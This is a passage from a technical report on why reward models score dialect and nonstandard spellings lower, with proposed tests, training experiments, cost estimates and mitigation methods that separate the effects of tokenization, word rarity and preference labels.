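The linguists had also distinguished between what is common in their dialect and what an assistant should write. All of them considered the filler "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", common in their dialect, but none thought an assistant should use it. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database. Speakers may still want some dialect, because Oh and colleagues did not offer them a fully standard American reply. In a separate comparison with an older conversion method, speakers praised the researchers' version for its local vocabulary and spelling.

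These results support a moderate penalty on heavy dialect in an assistant's ordinary replies, but not the same penalty in every setting, because preferences vary. When Finch and colleagues gave the chatbots voices, eight AAE speakers rated an African American voice reading standard English above a standard American voice on every quality. Adding a little AAE to the text still improved on the standard American baseline for warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to engage. A user who asks for song lyrics or a text message to a friend in AAE presumably also wants AAE.

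Preferences also vary among speakers of the same dialect. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), a survey of German dialect speakers, 71% favoured assistants that can respond to dialect input and 20% opposed them, though people who want an assistant to understand dialect may not want it to reply in dialect. Most (59%) opposed spelling or grammar checkers for their dialect, but 25% wanted them. Some opponents wanted their spelling to match their local pronunciation exactly, not an arbitrary standard imposed by software.

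An ordinary reward model averages over these differences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this for a labeller whose judgments change with stress or fatigue, and the same mathematics applies to labellers who disagree with one another. If labeller i has reward function rᵢ, the training data reflects

P(A preferred to B) = average over i of sigmoid(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B))

Suppose 90% of labels come from people who choose the standard answer 75% of the time, and 10% from people who choose it 30% of the time. The overall rate is 70.5%, so the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.87 between the standard and nonstandard answers. The smaller group's preference corresponds to a gap of −0.85. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.87 more precise. The reward model could learn to score answers differently for the two groups only if their prompts differed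 in some way, such as in dialect, and the data contained enough labels from each group.

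## Which tests on a finished reward model can separate the causes?

Five proposed tests, assembled from existing methods, could help separate the effects of splitting, rarity and preference labels in a finished reward model. Researchers have tried parts of these tests, but mostly on language models that answer questions or predict text.

### What affects what

The causes are connected, and a good test has to take the connections into account. In this causal diagram, each arrow means "affects":

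- frequency → number of tokens → reward
- frequency → surprisal → reward
- number of tokens → surprisal
- social standing of the variety → associations and preference labels → reward
- social standing of the variety → frequency

Surprisal is a proxy here for how well the base model knows a spelling. Common spellings have lower surprisal because the model sees more examples of them. Frequency also determines whether a spelling gets its own token, and Lesci and colleagues showed that having one lowers surprisal further. Quality filters may remove more text in a stigmatized variety, and labellers may also mark that variety down, so rarity and dislike tend to occur together.

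Splitting works partly by raising surprisal, so comparing spellings with equal surprisal removes part of the effect of splitting. It removes even more of the effect of rarity. Likewise, the language effect in the nested regressions that Zhou, Luo and colleagues ran leaves out anything that works through perplexity.

Comparing spellings at equal surprisal can also create a new bias. If a split spelling is as predictable as a whole one, something else must offset the split, often a higher frequency. That higher frequency can make splitting look harmless. To estimate the full effect of splitting, a researcher should hold frequency fixed and let surprisal vary. Holding surprisal fixed makes sense when the aim is to find what remains after accounting for splitting and rarity, namely the effects of labels and social associations.

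| Test | If splitting is the cause | If rarity is the cause | If labels or associations are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross token count with frequency | Split forms score lower at equal frequency | Rare forms score lower at equal token count | Even common one-token forms score lower |
| Cut the same text into different tokens | Standard text loses reward when split | Little change | Little change, unless the model takes the pieces for misspellings |
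| Compare strings around the vocabulary cutoff | Reward jumps at the cutoff | Reward changes smoothly with rank | No jump |
| Compare dialect with matched misspellings | No difference | No difference | Dialect and misspellings score differently |
| Vary spelling and grammar, in prompt and response | Only respelling lowers the reward | Both lower it, in line with surprisal | The penalty follows what labellers dislike |

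### Crossing token count with frequency

Rarer spellings usually take more tokens, so this test needs spellings that don't follow that pattern. "Wanna" is common and has its own token in some vocabularies. "Y'all" is also common, but a tokenizer that splits text at apostrophes needs more than one token for it. Rare respellings that take several tokens are easy to find.

Rare respellings with their own token are the hardest to find, because a string normally gets a token by being common. The best candidates are the last strings added to the vocabulary and strings that were common in the tokenizer's training text but scarce in the pretraining text.

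For each nonstandard spelling, the researcher would score the same assistant answer twice, once with that spelling and once with the standard one. Comparing the average reward gap across the four combinations of splitting and rarity would then separate their effects.

Christian and colleagues scored individual tokens as complete answers, as did Elle, so their tests cover only the one-token half of this design. Scores for isolated words can also differ from scores for longer text. In Elle's data, dialect-only tokens scored higher than standard-only ones, but whole problems in AAE had no consistent advantage. The test should therefore put the spellings in ordinary sentences.

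Studies of language models show how to build the word lists. Because rarer words may split into more tokens, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) also had to separate word frequency from token count. It repeated its experiments using only two-token words, and the results held.

*When More Becomes Less* (2026) began with 261 nouns, balanced between abstract and concrete and between high and low frequency, with the frequency cutoff at 5 on the Zipf scale (about 100 occurrences per million words). For each model family, it then kept only the nouns that were a single token. This left between 182 and 258 nouns, depending on the tokenizer, but only about 168 were a single token in every family. A list of respellings would probably shrink more, so a researcher may need a separate list for each reward model.

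### A decomposition with invented numbers

Suppose the test gives these results. All the numbers are invented, and extra surprisal is measured against the standard version.

| Group | Extra surprisal | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Common, one token | 0 nats | 0.10 |
| Common, several tokens | 1 nat | 0.25 |
| Rare, one token | 3 nats | 0.40 |
| Rare, several tokens | 4 nats | 0.55 |

Splitting adds 0.15 to the gap for both common and rare spellings. Rarity adds 0.30 for both whole and split spellings. The gap for a rare, split spelling therefore breaks down as

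0.55 = 0.30 (rarity) + 0.15 (splitting) + 0.10 (remainder)

The remainder is the gap for common one-token forms. These have no extra tokens or surprisal, so labels or social associations are the likely cause. A gap of 0.55 means the reward model predicts a 63% preference for the standard version. Without the splitting effect, the figure would be 60%.

Now suppose the researcher instead fits an equation with splitting and surprisal as the two predictors. This one matches all four groups exactly:

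gap = 0.10 + 0.05 × (1 if split, 0 if whole) + 0.10 × extra nats

Splitting now appears to add only 0.05, a third of its actual effect. The other 0.10 appears under the surprisal term, because splitting makes a spelling 1 nat harder to predict. A reader might blame pretraining for a penalty that the tokenizer caused.

Real results will probably be less tidy. For example, splitting might lower scores more for rare words than for common ones. Then no single percentage would describe its share of the penalty, and the researcher should report the effects on rare and common words separately.

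### Counting words in pretraining text

This test needs good frequency counts. The search tool *Infini-gram* (2024) provides them for several open collections of pretraining text, including Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, through a public website and an API. It counts sequences of any length, so it can look up a spelling regardless of how many tokens the spelling is split into. It can also count grammatical patterns such as "she be working". Indexing a new collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about two days on one large machine and requires 10 terabytes of storage.

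Counts are most reliable when the base model's training text is public. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counted every token in the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia, a family of open language models, and used the counts to build word lists with controlled frequencies. It counted tokens with and without a leading space separately, because a tokenizer treats "the" at the start of a word and "the" inside a word as different entries. With a reward model built on Pythia, respellings could be counted just as exactly.

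Most of the reward models in the dialect studies are built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral, whose developers have not published the pretraining text. A researcher would have to use an open text collection as a substitute.

Word frequencies can also come from an independent word list. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared models trained on different text, so it took frequencies from CELEX, a 1995 lexical database. CELEX works for dictionary words, but it is too old to be a good guide to online respellings.

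Errors in these counts would make some of the effect of rarity look like an effect of splitting. If two spellings are equally common in the substitute text but one is rarer in the real pretraining text, the rarer one is also more likely to be split. Repeating the analysis with counts from several text collections would show how sensitive the result is to these errors.

### The same letters in different tokens

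A test can also vary tokenization directly by giving a reward model the same answer split into different tokens. For example, "building" can be one token or two, "build" and "ing". The characters, meaning and word frequency stay the same, so any change in reward comes from the split.

The most useful version would split some words in the standard answer into more tokens, until it has as many as the dialect answer. If the reward gap then disappears, splitting explains it. If the gap stays the same, the extra tokens do little harm when the model reads the text.

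Zheng and colleagues controlled how finely text was split with BPE-dropout, which skips each byte-pair merge with a chosen probability. They varied this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and language models generally did worse as the pieces became smaller. AAE has only slightly more tokens than standard text, so very light splitting would be enough. This would disturb the model much less than feeding it single characters, as Elle did.

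For a scalar-head reward model, a short formula gives the change in score:

change in reward = w · (h(re-split) − h(normal))

Here h is the hidden representation at the end of the response and w is the head's list of weights. A researcher could average this change over many random splits of each answer. A consistently negative average would mean that splitting lowers the reward, while an average near zero with widely varying changes would mean that splitting only makes scores noisier.

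In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) measured the shift in brackets for OLMo-2-7B, an open language model. They compared the effects of re-splitting programming prompts and adding typos to them, using the representation at the last token, where a scalar head is also usually applied. As pretraining continued, the average shift from both changes levelled off in the earlier layers but grew in the final layer. A reward model could therefore be sensitive to splitting even if it interprets the text correctly. But the shift affects the score only if the head's weights respond to its direction, and the study did not include a reward head.

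A lower reward in this test would be hard to interpret, because language models tend to mistake re-split words for misspellings. The re-split text could score lower because labellers disliked typos, rather than because splitting damaged the model's understanding. One check is to compare re-split words with real misspellings that have the same number of tokens, as Tsuji and colleagues did with language models.

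Finding no change would be more informative, but it would rule out only an effect at the time of reading, not one from training.

The test may not transfer well to other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* found that random re-splitting lowered average performance across 27 languages by 24% for Llama 3.1, 11% for Qwen 3 and 10% for Gemma 3. Performance fell more in languages whose words already took more tokens. Even in English, models were more likely to answer a question wrongly after re-splitting if it had more tokens per word. So a researcher should re-split both the standard and the dialect answer and report the two changes separately. For some languages the test is barely possible because the tokenizer already splits text almost into single characters, as Qwen's does with Tamil and Bengali.

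### Around the vocabulary cutoff

The method of Lesci and colleagues avoids unfamiliar splits altogether, because it uses each string in the form the model saw during training. Replacing log-probability with reward in their equation gives

average reward = a + b × rank + ψ × W

where W again marks the strings inside the vocabulary. The averages would come from many answers containing each string. A positive ψ would mean that having its own token raises a string's reward. Because surprisal is free to vary, ψ includes the part of the effect that works through surprisal. It also includes whatever the model failed to learn during training because a string was split.

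The main obstacle is that developers publish the tokens in a vocabulary but usually not the strings that would have been added next. Lesci and colleagues say that this information was missing even for open models such as Pythia and OLMo, and that the tokenizers were often impossible to reproduce, so they trained their own tokenizers and models.

A researcher with a finished reward model could try to recover the missing strings by continuing the merges on an open text collection. But if that collection differs from the original, the strings outside the vocabulary will have been ranked on different text from those inside, which could create a false jump. As a safeguard, the researcher can plot the strings' frequencies in the open collection and check that they don't jump at the cutoff.

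The test also needs many strings. Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000, and their estimates were unstable in windows smaller than 500. Rewards are likely to be noisy because answers containing different strings also differ in content. If average rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across strings, a window of 5,000 gives ψ a standard error of about 0.06. The test could then easily miss an effect of 0.1.

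Few of the strings near the cutoff will be dialect spellings, and many will be names or word fragments. The result would therefore show whether splitting lowers rewards in general, but not how much of the AAE penalty is due to splitting.

### Dialect against matched misspellings

A researcher could test for a penalty specific to dialect by comparing a dialect answer with a misspelled standard answer that has the same number of tokens and the same total surprisal. Token splitting and rarity should then affect both about equally. If the dialect answer still scores lower, the reward model is responding to something else about dialect, such as its social associations or how labellers treated it.

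Elle made a similar comparison with language models, using text with randomly altered characters, but did not match token counts or surprisal. AAE reduced accuracy more than the altered text did, although both raised the models' uncertainty about the next token by similar amounts (0.29 nats for AAE and an average of 0.22 for the altered text). Elle did not repeat the comparison with reward models.

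Matching misspelled text to AAE on both surprisal and token count would take some work. At the rates Elle measured for AAE (0.56 extra nats per token and 0.07 extra tokens per word), a 200-word answer of about 250 tokens would have at least 140 extra nats but only about 14 extra tokens. To match this, the misspellings would need to add at least 10 nats for each extra token. A program could generate hundreds of misspelled versions and keep the closest match. If none is close enough, swapping in a real but wrong word, such as "weak" for "week", raises surprisal without adding tokens.

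The misspellings must also preserve the meaning, so swapping or inserting characters is better than deleting them. In Elle's check with a text-embedding model, tweets with swapped or inserted characters had similarity scores of about 0.95 to the originals, compared with 0.92 for AAE and 0.84 for tweets with 15% of their characters deleted.

The result would measure only part of the effect of preference labels. Labellers mark down ordinary misspellings too, so the comparison removes any penalty they apply equally to typos and dialect. If the misspelled and dialect answers score the same, the reward model may have no special bias against dialect, but labels could still be why both score below standard text. The test also cannot distinguish a social association learned in pretraining from one learned from labels, because both would leave the same difference in a finished reward model.

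### Spelling and grammar, prompt and response

Dialect text usually differs from standard text in both spelling and grammar. Testing their effects separately requires four versions of each reply: standard, respelled, with dialect grammar, and with both changes. Pairing each version of the reply with the same four versions of the prompt gives 16 combinations.

Running Mire and colleagues' grammar rules and respelling rules separately would produce versions of each text with only the grammar or only the spelling changed. If token splitting is the main cause, respelling should account for nearly all of the penalty. If grammar changes alone lower the reward, splitting can't be the full explanation.

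Mire and colleagues did vary the dialect of the prompt and reply separately, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues did the same with languages. The LLM judges in the latter study were influenced more by the language of the answer than by that of the question. For reward models, the useful quantity is how much the penalty on a reply changes with the prompt:

change in penalty = [r(s|S) − r(n|S)] − [r(s|N) − r(n|N)]

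Here s and n are the standard and nonstandard replies, and S and N are the standard and nonstandard prompts. Each bracket compares two replies to the same prompt, so any arbitrary difference in scores between prompts cancels. A positive result means the reward model penalizes a dialect reply less when the user also writes in dialect.

If token splitting alone caused the penalty, switching from a standard English prompt to a dialect prompt should change it little, since the reply contains the same tokens after either prompt. If rarity caused it, the penalty could shrink, because a dialect prompt makes a dialect reply easier to predict. Labels could have the same effect if labellers think it appropriate to answer people in their own dialect. Measuring the reply's surprisal after each prompt would help to separate these last two causes. Mire and colleagues found that the penalty shrank only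 slightly after AAE prompts, but their replies had an artificial style that may have lowered scores after any prompt.

### When rewriting changes too much

All tests that compare dialect with standard text need pairs of texts that differ only in the intended way. A program can change only the spelling of one word, but converting a whole answer into another dialect usually takes a person or a language model, and both tend to change other things too.

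*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct for unintended changes that a language model makes when it rewrites text. Suppose a researcher tests how a reward model responds to cheerful writing by having a language model make a gloomy review cheerful and comparing the two scores. The language model may also fix typos, which would raise the score for a different reason. RATE therefore has the language model rewrite the cheerful version to be gloomy again, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both have had their typos fixed, so that change cancels out.

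To test RATE, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. Comparing each original with a single rewrite gave a spurious negative effect, which grew as they added more typos. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

One of their examples also directly measures a typo penalty. FsfairX, one of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested, gave a score of −7.6 to a review with typos in about 30% of its words. After two rewrites, the text differed only in corrected typos and a few added commas, and it scored −5.6. The gap of 2.0 corresponds to an 88% predicted preference for the corrected version, although this is a single example.

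For dialect, a researcher could start with an answer that an AAE speaker wrote, have a language model rewrite it in standard English and then back into AAE, and compare the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues prove that their method gives the right estimate on average if the unintended changes from rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute under study.

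The first assumption is doubtful for dialect. A language model tends to tidy the text when writing standard English but may exaggerate the respellings when writing AAE, as Finch and colleagues found, and these changes would not cancel. The model might also correct "buildin'" as a typo when the researcher wants to change only the grammar.

To account for unintended changes, *BiasReducer* (2026) subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite for attributes such as length and emoji use. It also uses a separate part of its model to capture changes that different kinds of rewrite have in common. A dialect study could rewrite the standard answer in standard English, changing it about as much as the dialect version does, and subtract the resulting change in reward. This would remove the general effect of rewriting, but not the effect of unnatural AAE.

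AAE speakers would still need to check that the pairs sound natural and match in meaning. An automatic similarity score might miss a change such as "types" becoming "tops", because one wrong word barely changes the score of a long answer.

### Comparing reward models

Reward models with wide score ranges can dominate an average of raw gaps, as Elle notes. Cohen's d avoids this but doesn't measure strength of preference.

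For reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, it is better to convert each gap into a predicted preference with the sigmoid function before averaging. The share of a model's total gap due to each cause can also be compared across models. In the invented example, splitting accounts for 27% of the gap (0.15 out of 0.55), and this would stay the same if every score were multiplied by ten. However, shares become unstable when the total gap is near zero, as it is for some reward models on human-written AAE.

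Running five tests on ten reward models would give at least 50 results, and two or three would probably look significant at the usual 5% level even if no effect existed. Zang and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested reward models with ten kinds of altered text. They calculated significance by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference many times, which shows how large an average difference chance alone could produce. They also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The same procedure would work for pairs of standard and dialect answers.

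## Which experiments with new training or new labels can separate them?

A test on a finished reward model can't show how it would score "buildin'" if its labels or pretraining text had been different. The five experiments proposed below would change these one at a time. Researchers don't seem to have run them on nonstandard writing, but they have run parts of them to study other biases.

### Asking people to compare the two versions

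The simplest experiment needs no training. Raters see a prompt and two versions of one response, standard and nonstandard, and choose the better one. If a share p of them choose the standard version, the Bradley–Terry formula can be solved for the reward gap that matches their choices:

justified gap = ln[p / (1 − p)]

If 60% of annotators choose the standard version, their preference justifies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reward model's gap is 1.2, the remaining 0.79 needs another explanation.

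This subtraction assumes that a point of reward means the same for the model as for the raters, which is often false. Some training runs spread scores too far apart, and reward models fitted to ratings use a different scale.

The researcher therefore has to calibrate the model first. The same raters compare ordinary pairs of answers, all in standard English, and the researcher finds the multiplier k that best fits their choices:

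P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(k × [r(A) − r(B)])

If k is 0.5, the model's score differences are twice as large as the raters' choices support. Multiplying by k shrinks the gap from 1.2 to 0.6, which leaves only 0.19 to explain. The calibration pairs must not include dialect, because k would absorb part of the penalty under study. Using the same raters for both steps also helps with careless answers, which pull both sets of choices towards 50%.

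*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reward models in this way for five other features of responses. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60% of pairs, while the majority of human judges preferred it in 34%. For technical jargon, the figures were about 48% and 21%.

A study of spelling should use individual votes instead of majorities. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the standard version, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time, which raises the justified gap from 0.41 to 0.61.

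Small preferences take many votes to detect. For a true preference of 55%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.20, the number of comparisons is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and 0.05 is the distance from an even split. Detecting a 60% preference takes only about 194 comparisons.

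The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If each rater makes ten comparisons, and the choices of any one rater have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to nearly 1,500. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that shared working conditions can also cause correlations between different raters' choices.

The raters should include speakers of the variety, who know that "She be working late" isn't a mistake and means that she usually works late. The researcher should report results for speakers and non-speakers separately. Detecting a difference between 60% in one group and 50% in the other takes about 390 independent comparisons from each group.

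Any remaining gap could come from the original labels rather than the tokenizer or pretraining. The original labellers may have been stricter than these raters, especially if they were language models. Testing this requires training reward models on different labels.

### Crossing base models with labels

In a full grid, a researcher trains a reward model for every combination of base model and label set. Each combination needs several random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of new weights. The reward gap then splits into parts:

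gap = average + base effect + label effect + interaction + seed noise

The interaction is large if, for example, one set of labels produces a penalty in Llama but not in Qwen.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models to study their new benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and the published accuracies show how the split works. Two of the preference datasets came from Tulu, an Ai2 project, and Skywork.

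| Base model | Facts, Tulu data | Facts, Skywork data | Math, Tulu data | Math, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 |

For factual accuracy, differences between the datasets' averages account for 87% of the variation (179 of the 205 total squared deviations from the overall average), and differences between base models account for 10% (21). For mathematics, the datasets account for only 16% and the base models for 59%. The rest is noise and interaction between dataset and base model, which can't be separated with one figure per combination. These shares are only illustrative because each figure comes from the best of several training runs.

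Results also differ between biases in other grids. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped instruction datasets between the language models OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds per combination. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But both groupings were loose, scoring 0.10 for pretraining and 0.03 for instruction data on a measure with a maximum of 1. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, so a single run per combination could be badly misleading.

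Malik and colleagues also found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they had trained on. By contrast, the seven base models that Kumar and colleagues tested ended up with the same prefix biases after training on the same data. Because these results differ, penalties for nonstandard writing need their own experiment, in which several base models are each trained on several preference datasets.

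The label sets should cover the same response pairs, because swapping one whole dataset for another changes the responses as well as the judgments. Relabelling 77,000 pairs at about a dollar per comparison would cost about $77,000. It would be much cheaper to keep the ordinary pairs and their labels, add 1,000 pairs that differ only in spelling or dialect, and vary the labels on those. AAE speakers could supply one set of labels, other crowd workers a second and a language model a third. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed reward models' preferences with 500 to 1,000 added examples per feature, but they used the examples in a separate final training stage, where a large dataset could not dilute them.

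### Training on labels that are balanced for spelling

A reward model can't learn a spelling penalty from labels if spelling is unrelated to which response wins. A researcher could create this condition by splitting the pairs into four equal groups and respelling the chosen response in the first, the rejected response in the second, both in the third and neither in the fourth, without changing any labels. If a reward model trained on these pairs still penalizes the same kind of respelling, the penalty can't come from the labels.

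If the penalty disappears, the result is ambiguous, because balanced labels also teach indifference. Consider two versions of an answer that differ only in spelling, with each version winning half the time. For a reward gap g, the average loss is

−½ log sigmoid(g) − ½ log sigmoid(−g)

which is smallest when g is zero. Training would therefore reduce a penalty that the reward model inherited from its base model as well as one that it would have learned from labels.

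Researchers could also do a run with all nonstandard text removed from the preference data. The labels would then neither teach a spelling penalty directly nor correct an inherited one. A penalty that appears in this run but not in the balanced run probably comes from the base model, although labels that reward careful writing in general could still make the model score unfamiliar spellings lower.

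Kumar and colleagues tried to reduce the prefix bias they had found by balancing the training data. They made three copies of each training pair, put randomly chosen gender statements or no statement in front of the responses, and left the labels unchanged. The Llama 2 reward model trained on this data had almost no preference between "woman" and "man", and its overall accuracy barely changed. But it now clearly preferred responses without a statement, even though the prefixes were random and so the labels did not favor such responses. They interpret this preference as the model learning to recognize irrelevant text.

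Training with race statements also reduced the gender bias, though less than training with gender statements did. Balancing one kind of respelling might likewise affect others. A researcher could test this by balancing half of the spelling rules and measuring the reward gap on the other half.

A useful first step, before any training, is to count how often nonstandard responses win in the existing data. Bharadwaj and colleagues made similar counts for lists and jargon in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset. When only one response was formatted as a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. By the formula for the justified gap, a reward model that used no other information would learn preferences of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. Misspellings would need a larger sample. If 1% of responses contain a misspelling, only one response has one in about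 50 of 2,500 pairs, compared with about 1,500 of 77,000.

### Changing the text, then the tokenizer

The grid can separate labels from base models, but not pretraining text from tokenizers, since model families usually differ in both. To test the effect of pretraining text alone, a researcher could continue pretraining one copy of a base model on nonstandard writing and another on the same amount of standard writing about similar subjects, with the tokenizer unchanged. The second copy is needed because any extra training changes a model. The researcher would then train both copies as reward models on the same labels. If the reward gap is smaller in the copy trained on nonstandard writing, the rarity of such writing in the original pretraining text was part of the cause.

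Choosing the text may be harder than running the training. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) continued the pretraining of language models on Québec French, using 30 million tokens per experiment. The benefit depended on how well the model already handled the variety. The mix of sources mattered more than the amount of text, and literary writing produced most of the gain. Understanding of regional expressions improved more than grammar. So if extra AAE text leaves the reward gap unchanged, the researcher may have used the wrong text. Checking that the model's surprisal on AAE answers has fallen would help to rule this out.

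*DiaLLM* (2026) trains models on regional Englishes in a suitable order. It continues the pretraining of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on a collection with one million words per variety, then begins instruction and preference training. However, its Gemma model had already been through instruction training before this process began. A test of reward models should start from a model that has only been pretrained, so that earlier preference training can't influence the result.

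Training on real dialect text changes a model's associations as well as its familiarity with the spellings, a problem that invented spellings would avoid. A researcher could make up a respelling for each of 1,000 common words and add a random half of them to the extra pretraining text. The two halves would have similar token counts and no social history, so any clear difference in their average reward gaps after preference training would be an effect of exposure. One reward model would be enough for a first result, because the comparison is between words within the same model.

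The tokenizer experiment could use the same words and text, but with all the invented spellings appearing equally often and a random half getting their own tokens. The model has no representation for a new token, so the researcher would start each one at the average of its pieces' representations. If the single-token spellings receive higher rewards than the split ones, splitting lowers reward. Varying exposure and tokens together would also produce rare spellings with a single token, which hardly exist in ordinary vocabularies. Each rare spelling would still have to appear sometimes for the model to learn its token.

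These experiments would show whether exposure and splitting can change rewards, but not how much each contributes to the penalty on AAE. Measuring that would require pretraining complete models with different tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues have released 14 such models, and a researcher could turn each into a reward model using the same labels. However, the tokenizers differ in several ways, including vocabulary size, method and treatment of punctuation, so it would be hard to tell which property matters. The models' English training text was also FineWeb-Edu, in which Deas and colleagues found almost no AAE.

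The small size of these models may matter less than expected. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, altered text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%, 26% and 22%.

### Watching the gap during training

Researchers can find out when the penalty appears by saving copies of a reward model during training and testing each one. A penalty inherited from the pretrained model should be present early and perhaps shrink, while one that comes from the labels should grow. In 2026, Christian and colleagues saw the first pattern for value biases.

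*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found the opposite for another group of biases, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. Most pretrained language models rarely showed these biases, which developed largely in later training.

A researcher should save several copies of the reward model within the first few hundred training steps, and do the same in the run with balanced labels. Christian and colleagues saved theirs every 1,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step, so their earliest copy had already trained on 16,000 pairs, which could be enough to learn a simple rule about spelling from the labels. If the penalty appears equally early in both runs, the labels are unlikely to be the source.

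Each copy also needs its own calibration, because scores often spread out as training continues. If the reward gap grows from 0.3 to 0.6 while the score differences between good and bad answers also double, the penalty has not grown relative to the model's other preferences.

Starting reward models from different stages of one language model would extend this record to the stages before preference training. Malik and colleagues did so with Llama 3.1 8B and several models derived from it. Their reward models averaged 64.9% on their benchmark when started from the pretrained version and 72.8% when started from Meta's instruction-trained version. If the spelling penalty appears only in reward models built on the later stages, pretraining text alone can't explain it.

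### Cost and the smallest useful versions

The computing costs below are rough estimates for training a 3-billion-parameter reward model in two passes over 77,000 response pairs, with about 500 tokens per response. Each run processes about 154 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a run would take about five hours on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) performing 150 trillion operations per second. It would cost $10 to $15 at $2 to $3 per hour.

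| Experiment | Smallest useful version | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rater comparison | 780 independent comparisons, plus calibration pairs | $780, plus calibration |
| Base-by-label grid | 2 base models, 2 label sets, 3 seeds | 60 GPU-hours, plus $1,000 per human label set |
| Balanced labels | 1 base model; original, balanced and filtered data; 3 seeds | 45 GPU-hours |
| More nonstandard text | 1 base model, 30 million tokens with invented spellings | 6 GPU-hours |
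| New tokens, same text | The same, with tokens for half of the spellings | 6 GPU-hours |
| Reward models with different tokenizers | The 14 released models, 1 seed | 25 GPU-hours |
| Training checkpoints | Extra copies from the runs above | Storage and scoring |

The rater cost estimates use the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues paid crowd workers, $1 per comparison or about $15 an hour. Platform fees would add to this, and recruiting enough AAE speakers would probably cost more. Pretraining a new billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, so it makes sense to try the released models first.

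## What reduces the penalty, and does the right remedy depend on the cause?

Some remedies shrink the reward gap whatever caused it. Others change the labels, the pretraining text or the tokenizer, and each of these works only if the part it changes caused the penalty. Researchers have tested most of the remedies on other biases, such as a preference for long answers, but don't seem to have tested any on a reward model's penalty for dialect.

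### Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues, who measured how typos and paraphrases disturb reward models, also trained one to be more consistent. They took answers with human ratings, had a language model paraphrase each answer, and minimized the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the rating of answer y, y′ is the paraphrase and α is a weight, usually set to 10. The first term keeps the score close to the rating, and the second pulls the two versions' scores together. Suppose the rating is 3 and the model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.8. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so training mostly works on the difference between the versions. Adding the paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating would contribute only another 0.04, and this simpler method helped less in their tests.

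The table shows how often each reward model ranked two responses correctly. The altered text covers up to 28 kinds of change, including typos.

| Category | Standard training, original text | Standard training, altered text | Consistency training, original text | Consistency training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Tricky chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
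| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Consistency training roughly halved the gap in accuracy between original and altered text in both chat categories, partly because accuracy on the original text fell by 2 to 6 points. In the safety category, the model trained for consistency was less accurate on the altered text too.

The benefit carried over to changes that the model had not trained on. In chat, the average loss from changes other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. But the loss from paraphrasing itself barely changed in tricky chat (6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly in reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The extra term may make scores less sensitive to small changes in general, rather than teach the model which texts mean the same thing.

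Wu and colleagues don't report the gain for typos separately, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure the reward gap. But the second term of the loss is the squared reward gap between two versions of an answer, so a developer could replace the paraphrase with a dialect version and train the model directly to reduce the penalty. This should work whether the penalty came from the tokenizer, pretraining or labels.

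### Removing a direction or a neuron

Other methods edit a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues look for a bias in the hidden representation at the end of the response, just before the scalar head. To find the direction for length, they average the representations of wordy correct answers to math problems, subtract the average for concise correct answers and scale the result to length one. If p is this direction, they replace each representation h with

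h′ = h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p.

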